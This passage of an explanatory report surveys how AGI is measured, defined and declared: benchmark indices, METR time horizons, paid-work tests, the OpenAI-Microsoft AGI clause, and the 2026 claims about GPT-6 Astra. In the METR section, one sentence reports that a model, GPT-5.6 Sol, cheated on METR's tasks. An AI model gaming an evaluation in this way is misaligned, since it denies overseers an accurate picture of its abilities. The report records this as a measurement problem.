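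A computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone. Only differences between models matter, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and no value on it corresponds to AGI. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and found that a single number per model predicted most scores fairly well. However, some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Two models with the same ECI can therefore have quite different weaknesses. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.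 It warns that developers can inflate a model's score by optimising for particular benchmarks.

The index's ranking of models is probably more trustworthy than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, points out that the assumed S-shaped curve determines the distances. Another curve could fit the scores just as well and give different distances. People also design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the trend may come from the tests rather than the models.

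This matters because people now use the index to judge whether progress is accelerating. In November 2026, METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ho and colleagues had earlier tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. When there was no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, so they advised combining it with other evidence.

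### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure uses a familiar unit, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to have a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve:

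log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and are zero when the two are equal. Suppose a is 6, b is 1, and time is in minutes. The log-odds then reach zero at 64 minutes, which is the 50% horizon. The model should succeed 73% of the time on 32-minute tasks and 27% of the time on 128-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

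The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The model also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

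By 2026, METR was running short of tasks long enough to measure models' time horizons. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated.

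METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

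The trend in time horizons is better supported than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

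A steady doubling time doesn't mean that each doubling is an equal advance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the human times. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a problem of construct validity, since human time is a good proxy for difficulty only over some ranges. METR also lacked valid measurements of human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

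The choice of unit also affects how fast progress looks. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The gain over those two months equalled all previous progress when measured in hours, but was only one more doubling.

METR does not present the horizon as a measure of generality. Its original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a system with a one-week horizon in software might have a horizon of only an hour in some other kind of work.

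The November update gives some evidence of this unevenness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These are only two kinds of task, and both are unusual, but they test judgement that the earlier suite mostly left out.

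### Tests of paid work

Two benchmarks from late 2025 come closer to the economic definition of AGI. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, takes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

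The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects took people 29 hours on average and include animation, architectural drawings, audio editing and video games. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

In the first results, GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in about 39% of GDPval comparisons but completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects acceptably. The best systems scored 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on the test, someone in 2025 could have reported that AI was close to matching professionals or that it could do almost none of their work.

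The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. GDPval covers occupations that are mainly digital, and much of its work consists of documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and far more design, audio and video work, where one corrupted file can make the whole job worthless.

Scores also depend on the graders. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 won many comparisons on the appearance of its documents, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. A preference score doesn't show how bad the losing work was. An accountant who does slightly better work than a colleague on nine jobs but loses the client's money on the tenth would still win 90% of the comparisons.

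OpenAI reported GDPval scores of 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 three months later. Such results are good evidence that a model can do a wide range of office tasks when someone gives it a complete brief. They are weaker evidence about any one occupation, because the public set has just five tasks for each. A system that fails 45% of the tasks in an occupation would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right.

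Neither benchmark tests whether a system can hold a job. The imagined office system would probably do very well on GDPval, because each task is separate and none requires it to remember what a client said days earlier. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require continuing contact with a client. High scores on both would support a claim that a system can do much of the work people now give to freelancers, but OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which includes a great deal of work that can't be described in a self-contained brief.

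### An audit of the evidence

Forecasters often extrapolate these measures to estimate when AI will cross some threshold. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to make such a forecast and became an audit of why the public evidence couldn't support one. Costa assembled a record of 62 AI systems and 144 events up to 12 August 2026. The events include model releases, test results and corrections to benchmarks.

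Forecasting capability from computing power requires systems for which both are known. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, had compute estimates but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including all those released in 2026, which are the systems most likely to be near AGI.

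A second problem is that the tests changed. Costa compared seven systems that had horizons on both the original METR suite and its January 2026 replacement. If one system's horizon was four times another's on the old suite, it tended to be about 5.3 times the other's on the new one. METR (2026) had reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which is compatible with Costa's result because those intervals were wide. But someone who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake an effect of the new suite for faster progress.

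Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, with a harder successor. The gap between two models was either about the same size on both tests or twice as large on the newer one, depending on how one transformed the percentages. Only six systems had scores on both tests, so the data provided little evidence for either result. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale would require 23 to 31 shared systems.

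Most of the quantitative results, 52 of 71 (73%), also came from one source, METR. That equals two readings, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 systems with a horizon, so there is even less independent evidence than the count suggests. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis, and a different selection would give a different percentage. The missing overlap between compute and horizons is harder to dismiss, because a better sample can't supply what companies choose not to disclose.

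Costa opposes averaging everything into one AGI score and recommends a portfolio of measures instead. Costa also recommends a fixed panel of models that testers run on both the old and new versions of a benchmark. The panel seems the more useful proposal for tracking progress in a shared way, since it would let people replace tests that are no longer useful while keeping scores on the same scale.

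### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality directly, as a system's average performance across a wide range of tasks, rather than treat scores as signs of a hidden quality called intelligence. They think this requires neither a fixed list of important tasks nor a single trait that explains success. As evidence against intelligence tests, they show that models with higher ARC scores did not reliably do better in LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

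Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains it on two of the sports, and it fails at the third. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence", which may not exist. The last trains the robot to do well on average across all three. The example is a fair argument against assuming a hidden trait, but the last engineer has a complete list of sports. For AGI, Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, and people disagree about which tasks that sample should include.

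They also want a measure of how performance changes with difficulty, because one system might fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same average makes mistakes on trivial ones. Their formula gives a higher generality score to a system whose successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. But a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would score about 32 times as high as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The formula describes how predictable a system's failures are, so it needs to be paired with a separate measure of ability.

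Still, replacing "intelligence" with "performance on these tasks" would make many claims easier to check. People would argue about which tasks to include, and could at least propose additions, instead of arguing about whether a machine really has intelligence.

### Criteria agreed in advance

The forecasting site Metaculus has tried to set criteria for general AI before any system meets them. Since 2020, it has asked when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first general one. Each question has four requirements that a single unified system must satisfy. The system must be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an exam question, which rules out a bundle of separate programs.

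| Question | Requirement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Models have passed shorter tests; the contest ended in 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust test of working out what ambiguous words refer to | GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one in 2023; developers now rarely report it |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | GPT-4 passed the score in 2023; outsiders can't check the training data |
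| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have explored every room, but with far more than 100 hours of play |
| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No recognised pass appears to exist |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | No recognised pass appears to exist |
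| General | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Models passed the average in 2024 |
| General | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt | Developers now rarely report it |

Forecasters have argued over what would satisfy several of these clauses. The SAT requirement was meant to ensure that a system could do mathematics without memorising past papers. Developers now train models on much of the internet, so a system could far exceed the required score and still break the rule. The Atari requirement was meant to test learning, but a modern model has probably read a walkthrough of the game. A strict reader might say that no current system qualifies, while someone who goes by the question's purpose could say that several did long ago.

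The MMLU requirement, which in 2020 looked like one of the most objective criteria available, has a different flaw. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled, including wrong answers in the key. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below the required 75%.

The wording also makes the date depend on when someone runs the tests. A system might be able to meet every requirement for a year before anyone has a reason to give it an old Atari game or a model car. Metaculus staff decide how a question resolves, and participants accept this when they forecast. Their decision can end a dispute about points on the site without persuading anyone that the qualifying system is AGI.

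Answers to these questions show a large change in expectations. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on criteria like these fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even when the criteria included robotics. They also point out that few forecasts in the field have resolved, which makes it hard to tell whose predictions deserve trust.

People who can see the same published results disagree about AI progress. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s, while some AI company leaders expected it within one to four years. Nguyen and Fithian cite two high-profile pieces from 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, as starkly contrasting views of how quickly AI is advancing.

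A shared measure is useful for checking afterwards whose forecast was closer, but not for predicting what developers will invent next. Ho and colleagues calculated that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024, on the scale behind Epoch AI's index, would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. This was probably because developers had begun releasing models that reason at length before answering.

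## Who has had the power to declare that AGI exists?

Anyone can announce that AGI has arrived, but for several years an announcement by OpenAI could have had legal consequences. Under its contract with Microsoft, a decision that AGI existed would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The two companies repeatedly changed who would decide and on what grounds, and apparently dropped the provision in April 2026. OpenAI never made a formal declaration under any version of it, as far as is publicly known.

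### A decision for OpenAI's board

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) identifies that phrase as the start of the arrangement. AGI itself would stay with the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

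VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had built AGI. They would apply the definition in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If they decided that OpenAI had built such a system, Microsoft's licences would not cover it.

Declaring AGI would therefore have freed OpenAI's best technology from the claims of Microsoft, its largest investor, while declining to do so would have kept Microsoft interested in paying for more. Three of the six directors were OpenAI executives. The technology writer M.G. Siegler calls this "a huge conflict of interest", and according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. But Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, told VentureBeat that the board's legal duty was to OpenAI's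 mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so technical, but saw no legal obstacle. He thought there could be a "big dispute" if the nonprofit's mission ever clashed with Microsoft's commercial interests. The board was also less stable than its task required. Later that month it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and only one of the six directors kept a seat.

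### A threshold of about $100 billion

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder says this test was added to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

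OpenAI still made the decision, but the new test gave Microsoft much better protection against an early declaration, because OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Microsoft would also have lost less from a declaration than the original terms implied, if The Information's source was right that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

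Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took that as a sign of AGI. Conversely, if three companies built equally general systems and competed on price, all three might make little money. The word "ability" also left the financial test partly vague. OpenAI would have needed only a system that could earn $100 billion, not the profit itself, so the two sides could have disagreed about how much a system would earn.

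### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. They published no definition. The table shows what OpenAI said depended on the outcome. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API is the interface other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

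| Right or duty | Effect of AGI | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to host the API | Ends | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft | Ends when the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Ends when the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that comes sooner | OpenAI |
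| Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 | Continues, and covers models built after AGI | Neither |
| Limits on the computing Microsoft may use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology | Ends when OpenAI declares AGI | Microsoft |

The revenue share was probably the largest quantifiable item. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts it at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so Microsoft would have received about $2 billion from each $10 billion of sales before a verdict. The research rights may have mattered as much, because they covered models that OpenAI kept for internal use, and a near-AGI system would probably have been one of those at first.

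Microsoft also had reasons to want AGI declared. It held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake then worth $135 billion. If a declaration had raised OpenAI's value by a tenth, the stake would have gained about $13.5 billion. The new deal also let Microsoft pursue AGI independently, which The Decoder notes it had previously been barred from doing until 2030. A declaration would have lifted the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use in any attempt that relied on OpenAI's technology.

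The panel could reject a false claim, but the published terms didn't let the panel or Microsoft start an inquiry. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, the process would never have begun. The companies also didn't say what would happen after a rejection, such as whether OpenAI could make the same declaration again a month later.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two companies were to appoint the panel themselves and had not named its members or criteria. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they didn't share a definition of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* adds that the panel had no public standards and no independent oversight.

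Neither company appears to have announced any members of the panel. They may have chosen people privately, but there is no public evidence that the panel existed outside the contract.

### How the clause ended

Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. His remark had no visible effect on the contract. On 27 February 2026, in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, and that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. The statement does not show whether the $100 billion test was still part of the definition.

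Two months later, the companies replaced the terms that had made the definition valuable. Under the amendment OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but subject to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025.

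The new terms reduced the uncertainty for both sides. Under the October terms, the payments could have stopped the following year or continued for decades, depending on a panel with no known members. Now Microsoft can't lose them because of an early verdict that AGI exists, and OpenAI knows when they will end and the most it will have to pay. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

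Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones is more careful, noting that it isn't clear from the public documents why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel kept any function. Part of the clause may survive in Microsoft's access to research methods, which the April announcement doesn't mention. But Willison is probably right about the terms that involved large sums, because the published payment and licence terms no longer depend on a verdict on AGI.

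Another contract may still depend on a declaration of AGI. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, declaring AGI would bring OpenAI money from an investor instead of ending an investor's rights, and somebody would again have to decide what counts as AGI.

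### What a credible adjudicator would need

Companies in other industries have learned to avoid this kind of dispute. Reuters compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague early contracts led to fights, including a five-year lawsuit over what a bond covered after a 2008 storm. Many newer bonds pay out when wind at a named place reaches a stated speed. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, part of the price often depends on whether the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date.

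An AGI contract could copy this by naming tests and pass marks in advance. But a developer with billions of dollars at stake could train its system for the named tests, whereas nobody can control a hurricane's readings at a weather station. The contract would therefore need to fix the kinds of task, the human comparison group and the pass mark, but leave the questions to be written after the developer had submitted its system. The drug comparison fails because a regulator already exists to approve drugs, and its decision matters to many people besides the buyer and seller, whereas the AGI panel would have existed only for this contract.

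A panel's independence depends first on how its members are appointed. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third, which at least stops either side from choosing the majority. Publishing the members' names and financial interests would let outsiders object. The United Nations publishes the names of the experts on its scientific panel on AI, along with their countries and backgrounds, on its *Panel Members* page. That panel assesses AI's capabilities, risks and effects but has no power to certify AGI.

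*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, a white paper from Oxford written before the UN chose those experts, offers another useful idea.

The May 2025 white paper recommends a council of 40 member states and a separate committee of experts, to combine political legitimacy with scientific rigour. An AGI panel could divide its work similarly. People accountable to those affected would choose the definition of AGI, which is partly a judgement about what matters, and experts would then decide whether a system met it.

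The panel would also need more access than a paying customer has, so that it could rule out contamination and count failed attempts. Some evidence, such as a copy of the test questions in the training data, may come to light after the decision, so an appeal would have to allow new evidence as well as complaints about procedure. A neutral party could hold the disputed payments until the appeal period ended.

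Panellists could still disagree even if the criteria were fixed. Suppose a contract requires breadth, fast learning and autonomy, and each of three panellists thinks the system lacks a different one. Every requirement then passes by two votes to one, yet all three panellists believe the system is not AGI. The result depends on whether they vote on each requirement or on the conclusion, so the contract has to specify which, along with a rule for close votes. Requiring four votes out of five would favour whoever benefits from a finding that the system is not AGI, while a simple majority could let one person's opinion decide who receives billions of dollars.

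### A procedure for judging claims of AGI

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed DAF-AGI, a procedure for people who must decide whether to adopt someone else's definition of AGI. They use it to examine the definition before anyone examines a system.

The user starts by identifying what a definition counts as an achievement, such as completed tasks, paid work or efficient learning. The user then rates it low, partial or high on five criteria, giving written reasons:

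- whether competent people could agree on the result of its test
- whether it requires breadth that a claimant can't narrow after seeing the results
- whether it specifies the role of autonomy
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

The table gives Aguilera Briones's ratings.

| What the definition counts | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
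|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Level on DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (ARC) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The procedure gives no total score, because an average would hide the disagreements it is meant to expose. The user then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. A conflict of interest is relevant to whether the public should rely on a definition, even though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

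Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on a general claim about the AI of 2024 and 2025. It can also be applied to one later system, GPT-6 Astra. Suppose OpenAI asked a panel to certify Astra as AGI. Under a definition based on task performance, the panel would say yes if it accepted OpenAI's choice of tasks. Under the charter, the panel would need evidence about most paid work, which nobody has collected. DeepMind's grid still lacks a task list, and Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a profile of Astra's abilities.

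In Aguilera Briones's trial, the learning-efficiency definition counted against AGI because the best contest entry of 2025 had solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 has since removed that objection. This new evidence has narrowed the disagreement under that definition, but it can't settle which definition to use.

The record of interests would show that OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and would benefit from a finding that Astra met it. The charter names no certifier and provides no appeal. The procedure would thus give the panel a list of issues to settle before it voted, but no verdict on Astra. That list would have been useful to the people drafting the Microsoft contract, but frustrating to anyone who needed a quick answer.

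The ratings are debatable. The profile of human abilities is rated highly for having an agreed test, even though two graders can reach different totals. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent users would give the same ratings, and that wider use of the framework would benefit its author professionally. An easy first check would be to give ten people the rules and compare their ratings of OpenAI's charter.

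### What governments and outside evaluators judge instead

Government institutes don't certify AGI. Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mostly investigate specific dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports likewise concerned sabotage and automated research.

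These questions are easier to act on. An evaluator can test a model's hacking ability without deciding whether it is intelligent, and a narrow system can be dangerous too. Acting on them can also require less certainty. A 20% chance that a model would help an amateur make a pathogen is a good reason to delay its release, but a 20% chance that it is AGI would be a poor reason to end a company's contractual rights. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a standard meant to trigger early protection can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a final verdict.

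Companies mostly decide for themselves when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Aguilera Briones reports that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under its policy, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a record of changes to its policy, and says it wants independent review.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to have more power. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to companies' own tests and assessments by qualified third parties. Governments would set the requirements and concentrate on the most consequential risks.

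The existing US arrangement is formally weaker. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but companies have reason to cooperate. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

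In thirty days, an institute can run many tests for known dangers, but it cannot find out whether a system can hold a job for a year. If its access is tied to releases, it also learns little about systems that developers keep for internal use. It might still be among the first outsiders to recognise a near-AGI system, because its tests of hacking and automated research would detect some of the system's abilities. It would probably report those abilities as dangers, without having to decide whether the system was AGI.

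## What happened when AGI was announced in September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said outright that it had. Neither gave a definition or a test, so critics and supporters had to choose their own. Much of the resulting argument was about what "AGI" means, but some was about what Astra can do, and evidence can settle that part.

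### Earlier claims

Researchers had made similar claims before, with more supporting argument. In March 2023 a Microsoft team with early access to GPT-4 published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The team used a definition of intelligence, endorsed by 52 psychologists in 1994, that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. To avoid questions the model might have memorised, they invented odd tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for typesetting diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They admitted that their method was subjective and informal. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the tests, because OpenAI released a different version of the model.

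In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They said that general intelligence requires breadth and competence but not perfection, since no person is good at everything, and they counted success in the Turing test as evidence.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, replied in Nature with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse good test results with the flexibility that "AGI" originally meant. Like Block, they stress that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment, language models and people often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to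 withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. A test that recorded only the ratings would have missed much of this difference.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also treat economic definitions as a recent dilution of the term, though the earliest known definition, Gubrud's from 1997, already included replacing people in industrial and military work.

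### What Brockman claimed

At the press briefing for Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He also predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and said that it "might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

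Reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger, since the clause with Microsoft had lapsed, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from the technology site The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Brockman's strongest remark was "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society credits it to an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, but the blog StudioMeyer says he made it at the briefing. StudioMeyer's account fits The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which cites the Washington Post for a shorter version of the remark to reporters.

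The interview itself, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, took place before the launch and is vaguer about the model. Brockman said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said "it hasn't played out like that at all".

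In these remarks, Brockman expressed a personal belief that AGI had arrived and guessed which model people would later associate with it. He was not making a declaration on behalf of OpenAI. The headline "Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived" fairly reports his opinion, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about Astra.

Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when Stratechery's interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning. He replied that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He regarded the mechanism as a detail, so either a model that writes notes to itself or one that changes its own weights could qualify. This would make a reasonable test if someone specified how much a system must learn and how long it must retain what it learns, but Brockman specified neither.

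OpenAI's published definitions would not have settled the matter either. One describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans that meant, and smarter at what. The other, in OpenAI's charter, requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's own GDPval test is partly relevant to that standard, but the launch announcement gave no GDPval score for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in late October. OpenAI had published such scores for earlier models, so outsiders had less evidence about paid work than they might have expected.

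Brockman told Stratechery that the ability to use a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse had "really crossed the threshold for me". On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of this skill, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to EconoTimes. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the older model. This is a clear improvement, especially in speed, but the scores show no obvious threshold between the two models.

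### Huang's second announcement

On Sunday 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra and said OpenAI had trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He deleted an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. The television host Jim Cramer said the release was a win for Nvidia, and the head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee". Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

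Huang plainly had an incentive to make the claim, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to pursue AGI. That doesn't make the claim false, but it means the claim needs more than his authority to support it. He knows a great deal about the hardware behind Astra, but that doesn't mean he has tested what Astra can do.

It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot pointed out. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Fortune, 2026). He added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable.

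If AGI already existed by that definition in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September. Huang may have had a stricter definition in mind the second time, or he may have been celebrating a customer's product, but readers couldn't tell which because he gave no definition. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question by corporate fiat.

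### AGI Society's comparison

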